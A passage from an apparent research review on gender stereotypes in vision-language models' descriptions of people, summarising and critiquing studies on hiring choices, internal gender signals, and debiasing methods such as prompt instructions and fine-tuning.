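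Raj and colleagues publish hiring choices by gender for cooking and programming, using photographs of men and women from five ethnic groups, but these choices apparently weren't between men and women. For both jobs, Llama 3.2 11B's selection rates across the five groups average 50.0% for men and 50.0% for women. This is what would happen if every picture paired two men or two women and the model always chose one of them. Gemini 3 Flash selected men for cooking 25% of the time and women 15%. Raj and colleagues see signs of gender stereotypes in Gemini's choices. If the two people in each picture were of the same gender, though, Gemini just chose someone more often from pairs of men than from pairs of women.

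The results for other groups are more useful here because they show that a favorable impression doesn't guarantee a favorable decision. The models tended to associate German and Greek people with competence but seldom selected them, while they stereotyped Black, Moroccan and Nepali people heavily but selected them often. Raj and colleagues conclude that bias on one kind of question can't be inferred from bias on another. The same may well be true of gender, and testing this would only require many more pictures that pair a man with a woman.

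### Filling in a form

*VisBias* uses a less direct test. The researchers took a personal information form with 20 fields, including gender, occupation, income and personality type, and filled in five fields at random. They showed models a picture of the form and asked them to guess the rest. They checked whether the answers in one field shifted with those in another, for example whether forms for women listed different occupations from forms for men. Human raters judged which of the strongest associations were socially biased.

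The researchers report gender stereotypes in the models' guesses about occupation and personality. Only GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could or would do the task, and each completed 400 forms. Each picture shows a form instead of a person, so the test measures what a model associates with the word "female", not how it responds to a woman's appearance. In many forms the model also had to guess the gender, so a link between "nurse" and "female" could mean that it assumed a nurse was a woman, rather than that it guessed a woman was a nurse.

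### The missing experiment

No study described here tests whether people treat someone differently after reading a model's description of them. The letters are the closest evidence, but they are longer than captions, and their writers knew the applicants. Communal adjectives made up 0.69% of the letters' words. At that rate, only about one in three 50-word captions would contain one, so any effect of a single caption would probably be small.

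Gender is also much easier to notice in a caption than any difference in praise. *VisBias* lists the words that best distinguished descriptions of women from those of men. For the five vision-language models it tested, these were mostly pronouns and words for clothes and hair, with "nurses" and "doctor" among the few exceptions, and none was a word for warmth or competence. Someone who reads "she" may apply their own stereotypes whatever adjectives follow.

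An experiment could separate the effect of a model's wording from readers' own bias. Readers would rate people for a particular job using only captions that a model wrote for matched pictures of men and women, without seeing the pictures. Each caption would use "he" for some readers and "she" for others. Differences in ratings between captions with the same pronoun would show the effect of the wording, and any difference when only the pronoun changed would show the readers' bias. The experiment would also show whether a word such as "confident" helps a man more than a woman, which is plausible because assertive women can face penalties. About 150 readers per version should be enough to detect an effect of a third of a standard deviation, but detecting a smaller effect would take many more.

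## Where do the differences come from, and what reduces them?

A model might call a woman "graceful" and a man in the same scene "distinguished". The difference could come from the pictures and captions in its training data, the language model inside it, its instruction and safety training, or examples that a user placed in the prompt. Research on these causes can suggest but not establish where the differences arise, because it mostly measures something other than warmth and competence, such as toxic wording or guesses about a person's gender.

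### Training images and captions

Models' answers closely follow the labor market, which is the clearest sign that they learn gender differences from their data. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach et al.) found that the occupations models linked most strongly to men included construction worker, carpenter and mechanic. Women held less than 5% of each of these jobs in the United States in 2023. The occupations linked most strongly to women included hairdresser, nurse, secretary and receptionist, where women held 87–92% of the jobs. Models whose answers followed the labor market less closely had smaller gender gaps.

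This pattern doesn't show whether the differences come from pictures or text, because a model could learn from either that most nurses are women. It also covers only jobs, and there are no official statistics on how many women are capable or friendly. Models don't simply copy what they read about character either, since they link "weird" and "awful" to men, contrary to how most writers use those words.

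A direct test would count how often the captions in a training collection describe men and women as "confident" or "friendly", then compare the counts with those from the model's captions. A stronger test would train two copies of a small model on captions that differ only in those words.

### The language model inside

Howard and colleagues compared five vision-language models with the language models they were built from. Instead of showing each language model a picture, they told it that it was looking at a picture of, for example, an Asian female doctor. They then made the usual request for five keywords describing the person's characteristics. For each set of matching people, they subtracted the lowest toxicity score from the highest.

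The table shows the average gap on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper reports the scores with pictures and the difference between those and the text-only scores. Subtracting that difference from the scores with pictures gives the text-only scores.

| Vision-language model | Language model inside | Race and gender: picture | Race and gender: text only | Physique, age and gender: picture | Physique, age and gender: text only |
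|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna 7B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| LLaVA-7b | Vicuna 7B | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| LLaVA-13b | Vicuna 13B | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | Gemma 2B | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Most of the average gap is present without any picture, and adding vision usually makes it somewhat larger. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-7b start from the same language model, but only LLaVA-7b's gap grew. This may be because InstructBLIP's developers left the language model unchanged when they connected it to images, while LLaVA's developers trained it further. One pair of models isn't enough to confirm this.

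The gaps with and without pictures were also correlated, with coefficients from 0.50 for LLaVA-Gemma to 0.77 for LLaVA-7b. The published p-values imply about 50 data points per model, so each point is probably an occupation. If so, occupations with large gaps in text also tended to have large gaps with pictures. The correlation doesn't show whether the same group received the worst descriptions in both cases, because the measure records only the size of the gap, not which group was at either end.

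Howard and colleagues conclude that reducing bias in a language model before adding vision could help. That is reasonable for toxic wording, but it may not hold for competence. The evidence on other measures is mixed. Among the LLaVA-1.6 models that Girrbach and colleagues tested, the two built on Vicuna had gender gaps on relatively few occupations, while the one built on Mistral had gaps on 72% of occupations. This suggests that the language model matters. But LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-RLHF-7B, which share a language model, had very different results on skills.

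### Reading gender from the layers

A model's output may differ from its internal associations. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) examined this in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, using AI-generated images of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, with 60 images of each. A person removed any image with visible signs of gender.

The researchers tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. In each of these models, the language model processes a picture in a long series of layers, and every layer computes a new list of numbers for each patch of the image. The researchers scored these lists as follows:

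1. They chose 21 words associated with women, such as "mother" and "she", and 21 associated with men, and computed the model's embedding of each.
2. They converted a patch's numbers at a given layer into the same form as the word embeddings.
3. They found the 20 words most similar to the patch, counted each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and took the average. A patch close to 14 female words and 6 male ones scores (14 − 6) / 20, or +0.4.
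4. They averaged the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction to get a score for the whole picture.

The method passed three checks. Ten scenes without people scored close to zero, and adding a man or a woman to a kitchen moved the score in the expected direction around that person. Shuffling the gender labels on the words removed 98% of the signal.

The Qwen models and InternVL almost always avoided gendered words when asked what the person was doing. When asked to guess "male" or "female", they mostly chose "male", even for jobs held mostly by women. The four models guessed that 88–97% of the hairdressers were men, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Makeup artist was the only occupation for which all four mostly guessed "female".

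For some occupations, the models' internal scores did not match their guesses about gender. The scores for pictures of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle layers, but the models' pooled guesses were mostly "male". The female signal peaked partway through the network and fell sharply in the last layers, while the male signal for firefighters and construction workers lasted to the end. No occupation had internal scores that leaned male but guesses that were mostly "female".

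Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as a filter that suppresses female associations. The fall in the score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the useful information may already have moved to the text by the time it fades from the image patches. A model of this kind computes its answer at the end of the text, using what earlier layers computed for the patches. It doesn't use the final layer's output for the patches, so a change there can't affect the answer.

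The researchers' interventions are better evidence that the middle layers matter. In Qwen2-VL, they removed the component of each image patch's numbers that separates female words from male ones, at layer 16 only. The share of nurses the model guessed were female fell from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers fell from 60% to 40%. Adding a female component in the middle layers raised the share of "female" guesses for three other sets of pictures from about 22% to 100%, while adding random numbers of the same size had almost no effect. These tests used only 20 or 30 images per occupation, and they don't show where the supposed filter is.

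Clothing color also changed the internal scores. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs, compared with blue ones, more than doubled the female signal for nurses. The researchers suspect that the model learned this from training images in which pink appears in feminine settings, but they did not examine the training data.

The paper also tested Qwen2-VL on the names of occupations without pictures. For nurses, librarians and florists, the female signal then grew in the late layers instead of fading as it did with pictures. The paper concludes that the associations originate in the image encoder. That goes beyond the evidence, because the fading happens inside the language model's layers, where a patch of a picture and the word "nurse" play different roles. The comparison does show that the language model handles pictures and occupation names differently.

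These findings concern gender labels and occupations. The models seldom mistake a clearly visible woman for a man, so suppressed female associations can't easily explain why a caption calls her "capable". The same method could be used to study competence stereotypes by replacing the gendered words with words for high and low competence, then scoring matched pictures of men and women. This would show whether the competence gap already exists in the middle layers.

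### Competence inside text-only models

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used a similar method to study competence, but with text and with the model's user as the person being judged. They took sentences that an expert might write, such as one about having studied a topic for years, and sentences that a beginner might write. They used the difference between a model's average internal numbers for the two sets as an "expertise" direction. They then added a phrase such as "I'm a woman" to professional questions and measured how far the model's internal numbers moved along that direction.

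The expertise direction affects decisions. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates in a set of 111 résumés. Pushing the model's internal numbers toward expertise raised that share to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%.

The result for gender is unclear. Fuentes and Mueller write that the expertise scores vary with gender even where the complexity of the models' answers does not, but in the caption of their main figure they report no significant differences by gender or race. Differences within single occupations might explain the conflict, since they report that averages can hide them. The study therefore provides a good method for finding hidden competence gaps but little evidence of one between men and women.

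### Instruction and safety training

Instruction tuning changes how models write about people, but it may not create the underlying associations. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B with the same model before this tuning. In both versions, the female signal rose in the middle layers and faded in later ones, but it faded less in the earlier version. In this model, at least, instruction tuning seems to have strengthened an existing pattern.

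Training on human feedback doesn't reliably remove gender gaps. LLaVA-RLHF received such training, and its 7-billion-parameter version had very few gaps on skills. But the 13-billion-parameter version was among the most biased models on traits and had gaps on 53% of occupations, more than any other model in the LLaVA-1.5 series. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

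Safety training might matter more for warmth and competence than for gender labels. It discourages rude wording but not uneven compliments. Researchers could test its effect by comparing warmth and competence scores for one model's captions of the same matched pictures before and after instruction tuning. The untuned version can't follow a request for a description, but it can continue a phrase such as "A photo of a person who looks".

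### Examples in the prompt

Xiang and colleagues showed that including example pictures in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, can reverse a model's gender gap. They compared sets of up to eight examples that showed only men, only women, or equal numbers of each, or that were chosen at random.

The examples pushed most models toward the gender shown, mainly by causing mistakes about the other. The effect was largest when a model had to choose between "his" and "her" for a professional pictured with another person. After eight examples of men, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women, compared with 9.7% after eight examples of women. Phi-3.5-Vision was wrong about 67.5% of the men after examples of women, and 9.4% after examples of men.

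The effect on ordinary captions was far smaller. Phi-3.5-Vision, which had the largest difference on the main caption collection, got the gender of 2.25% of the women wrong after examples of men and 0.79% after examples of women. The examples barely changed accuracy on questions about pictures. Xiang and colleagues conclude that gendered examples matter only when the task calls for gendered words.

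Many systems automatically choose the examples most similar to the new picture, which can accidentally introduce an imbalance. When the researchers chose examples this way from a collection with twice as many men as women, Phi-3.5-Vision's errors tilted against women slightly more than when every example showed a man. Standard scores for caption quality barely changed, so a developer who monitored only those scores would not have noticed the tilt.

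Balanced examples are safer than one-sided ones, but they aren't always better than none. With no examples, Phi-3.5-Vision's error rate was 0.09 percentage points higher for women than for men. The gap grew to 0.75 points with eight balanced examples.

Xiang and colleagues also tried replacing the example photographs with synthetic images generated from the same captions. They compared errors only in captions that mentioned gender, because the models mentioned it less often after seeing synthetic images. The largest reduction was in Phi-3.5-Vision's gap, which fell from 2.53 points to 1.63. Most of the other changes were under half a point, and a few increased the gap.

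None of these tests measured warmth or competence. Examples in the prompt could easily affect both, because they also show the model which qualities to mention. An experimenter could include captions that praise women's kindness in one set of prompts and captions that praise their skill in another, then check whether the model's new captions follow the same pattern.

### Training a model to answer evenly

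Girrbach and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on remedies for traits and skills. They tried five methods on five models: LLaVA-1.5-13B, two LLaVA-1.6 models, MobileVLM-7B and InternVL2-8B. Four of the methods use the same loss, a number that training or pruning tries to make smaller:

$$\mathcal{L} = |p(\text{yes}) - 0.5| + |p(\text{no}) - 0.5|$$

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.2 when asked whether someone is honest, the loss is 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.5. The loss is zero only when both probabilities are 0.5.

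The methods change different parts of the model:

- **Instructions** add a sentence to the prompt, such as a reminder not to judge people by their appearance. This method needs no training.
- **Prompt tuning** inserts 20 artificial "words" near the start of the prompt. Training adjusts the numbers that represent them and leaves the model unchanged.
- **Pruning** deletes parts of the language model that matter a lot for the loss but little for general performance.
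- **Low-rank adapters** add small trainable matrices to the language model, whose original parameters stay fixed.
- **Full fine-tuning** adjusts all the parameters in the language model's main layers.

The researchers trained on half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested on the other half. The table shows the average share with a significant gender gap and the score on MME, a general test of how well a model understands pictures.

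| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1,774 |
| Instructions | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1,728 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 1,532 |
| Pruning 10% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1,474 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1,470 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 762 |

Five models with ten test traits each make 50 tests, so the original fraction of 0.86 means 43 gaps. Instructions removed only three of these gaps, while full fine-tuning removed 24. Girrbach and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning as the best compromise, and adapters for developers who want to preserve more of the model's ability.

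Prompt tuning removed the most gaps but seems to have broken the models. The tuned models averaged 762 on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions in 14 categories. Each picture comes with one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", and a model earns extra points for getting both right. Random guessing would score about 1,050, and always answering "yes" would score 700. The low average suggests that the tuned models often gave the same answer regardless of the picture, and a model that doesn't use the picture treats men and women alike.

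The averages also obscure the fact that fine-tuning increased the number of gaps in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had the fewest of the five models before fine-tuning. In InternVL2-8B, which had the most, fine-tuning halved the gaps on traits and removed nearly all of those on skills and occupations.

### Why even answers are not fair descriptions

The loss never compares men with women. It pushes every answer about every person toward an even split between "yes" and "no", so any gender gap shrinks only as a side effect. The loss also treats "unsure", the most accurate answer to these questions, as badly as a confident "yes":

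| Model's answer | p(yes) | p(no) | p(unsure) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain of "unsure" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Split between "yes" and "no" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Girrbach and colleagues chose this loss because many models initially gave "unsure" a low probability. They also wanted to stop the models from lowering both probabilities by ignoring the instructions. In their examples, the tuned models ended up giving all three options similar probabilities, so they were choosing almost at random and had not learned that the question is unanswerable. The researchers suspect this happened because they had shuffled the options, which taught the models to treat the letters A, B and C alike.

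The number of significant gaps is also an incomplete measure of improvement. Suppose the average probability of "yes" for "friendly" is 62% for women and 55% for men, and training moves every answer nine tenths of the way to 50%. The averages become 51.2% and 50.5%, but the spread of the answers shrinks by the same proportion as the gap, so the gap stays just as significant. This might be why LLaVA-1.5-13B looked worse after tuning. Publishing the average gaps before and after tuning would show whether it is.

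The largest uncertainty is whether the training affects captions, because it changed the probabilities of single letters and the researchers did not test free descriptions. A tuned model could give equal probability to a woman being competent or not and still call her "graceful" in a caption. A more suitable loss would penalize differences between a model's descriptions of matched pictures and include a second term to preserve accurate details about each person.

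### Asking the model not to stereotype

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply because they can be used with any model without retraining. Howard and colleagues tested five, and the results depended heavily on the wording. The table shows two with nearly the same meaning. The direct one tells the model not to base its judgment on race, gender, age or body type, while the polite one asks it to be mindful that people should not be judged on these things.

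The scores are for keywords about people who vary in gender and physical characteristics. Each score is the 90th percentile of the toxicity gap across the picture sets.

| Model | No instruction | Direct instruction | Polite instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| LLaVA-7b | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| LLaVA-13b | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

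The direct instruction roughly halved the gap in three models and increased it in LLaVA-Gemma, the smallest model. Howard and colleagues suggest that small models may struggle to follow several instructions at once.

These improvements probably have little to do with gender. In this set of pictures, the most toxic replies were mostly about obese people of either gender. For pictures that varied by race and gender, the researchers tested a different instruction with their five main prompts, and it raised or lowered the equivalent score by no more than 0.05. Toxicity is also a poor measure of gender stereotypes, because an instruction can stop a model from insulting anyone without changing which compliments it gives to women. Instructions may work better in newer models, which generally follow them more reliably, but that needs testing with warmth and competence scores.

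### Descriptions that name no gender

Some accessibility and fairness researchers recommend that models describe visible features, such as short hair or a defined jawline, instead of calling someone a man or a woman. This avoids guessing the person's identity, but readers may still infer a gender. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) tested whether they do, using 316 phrases from language models, human writers and novels.

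In a survey, 304 American participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had the feature described by each phrase. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one of the three groups, which discouraged direct comparisons. For 53% of the phrases, ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others. About 5% of such tests would be significant by chance alone, so most of these associations are probably real.

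The phrases that people wrote for the study divided men and women most sharply. The higher one of these phrases scored for women, the lower it tended to score for men (correlation −0.61). Phrases from novels that scored higher for women also tended to score higher for men (correlation 0.27).

Participants saw each phrase alone, and the study did not use captions from vision-language models. A full caption might reveal more about the person's gender, since it combines several features with clothes and a setting. Even if a caption hid the person's gender, the praise could still differ between men and women, because changing "she" to "the person" does not remove words like "graceful".

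The finding also makes it harder to hide gender from people who rate captions in experiments. Removing pronouns isn't enough if the caption mentions a beard or an hourglass figure, and such a caption would sound strange with "he" changed to "she". Wan and colleagues trained a language model to predict their participants' ratings, and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with ratings of phrases it had not seen. Researchers could use the model to find phrases that still suggest a gender and remove them before anyone rates the captions for warmth and competence.
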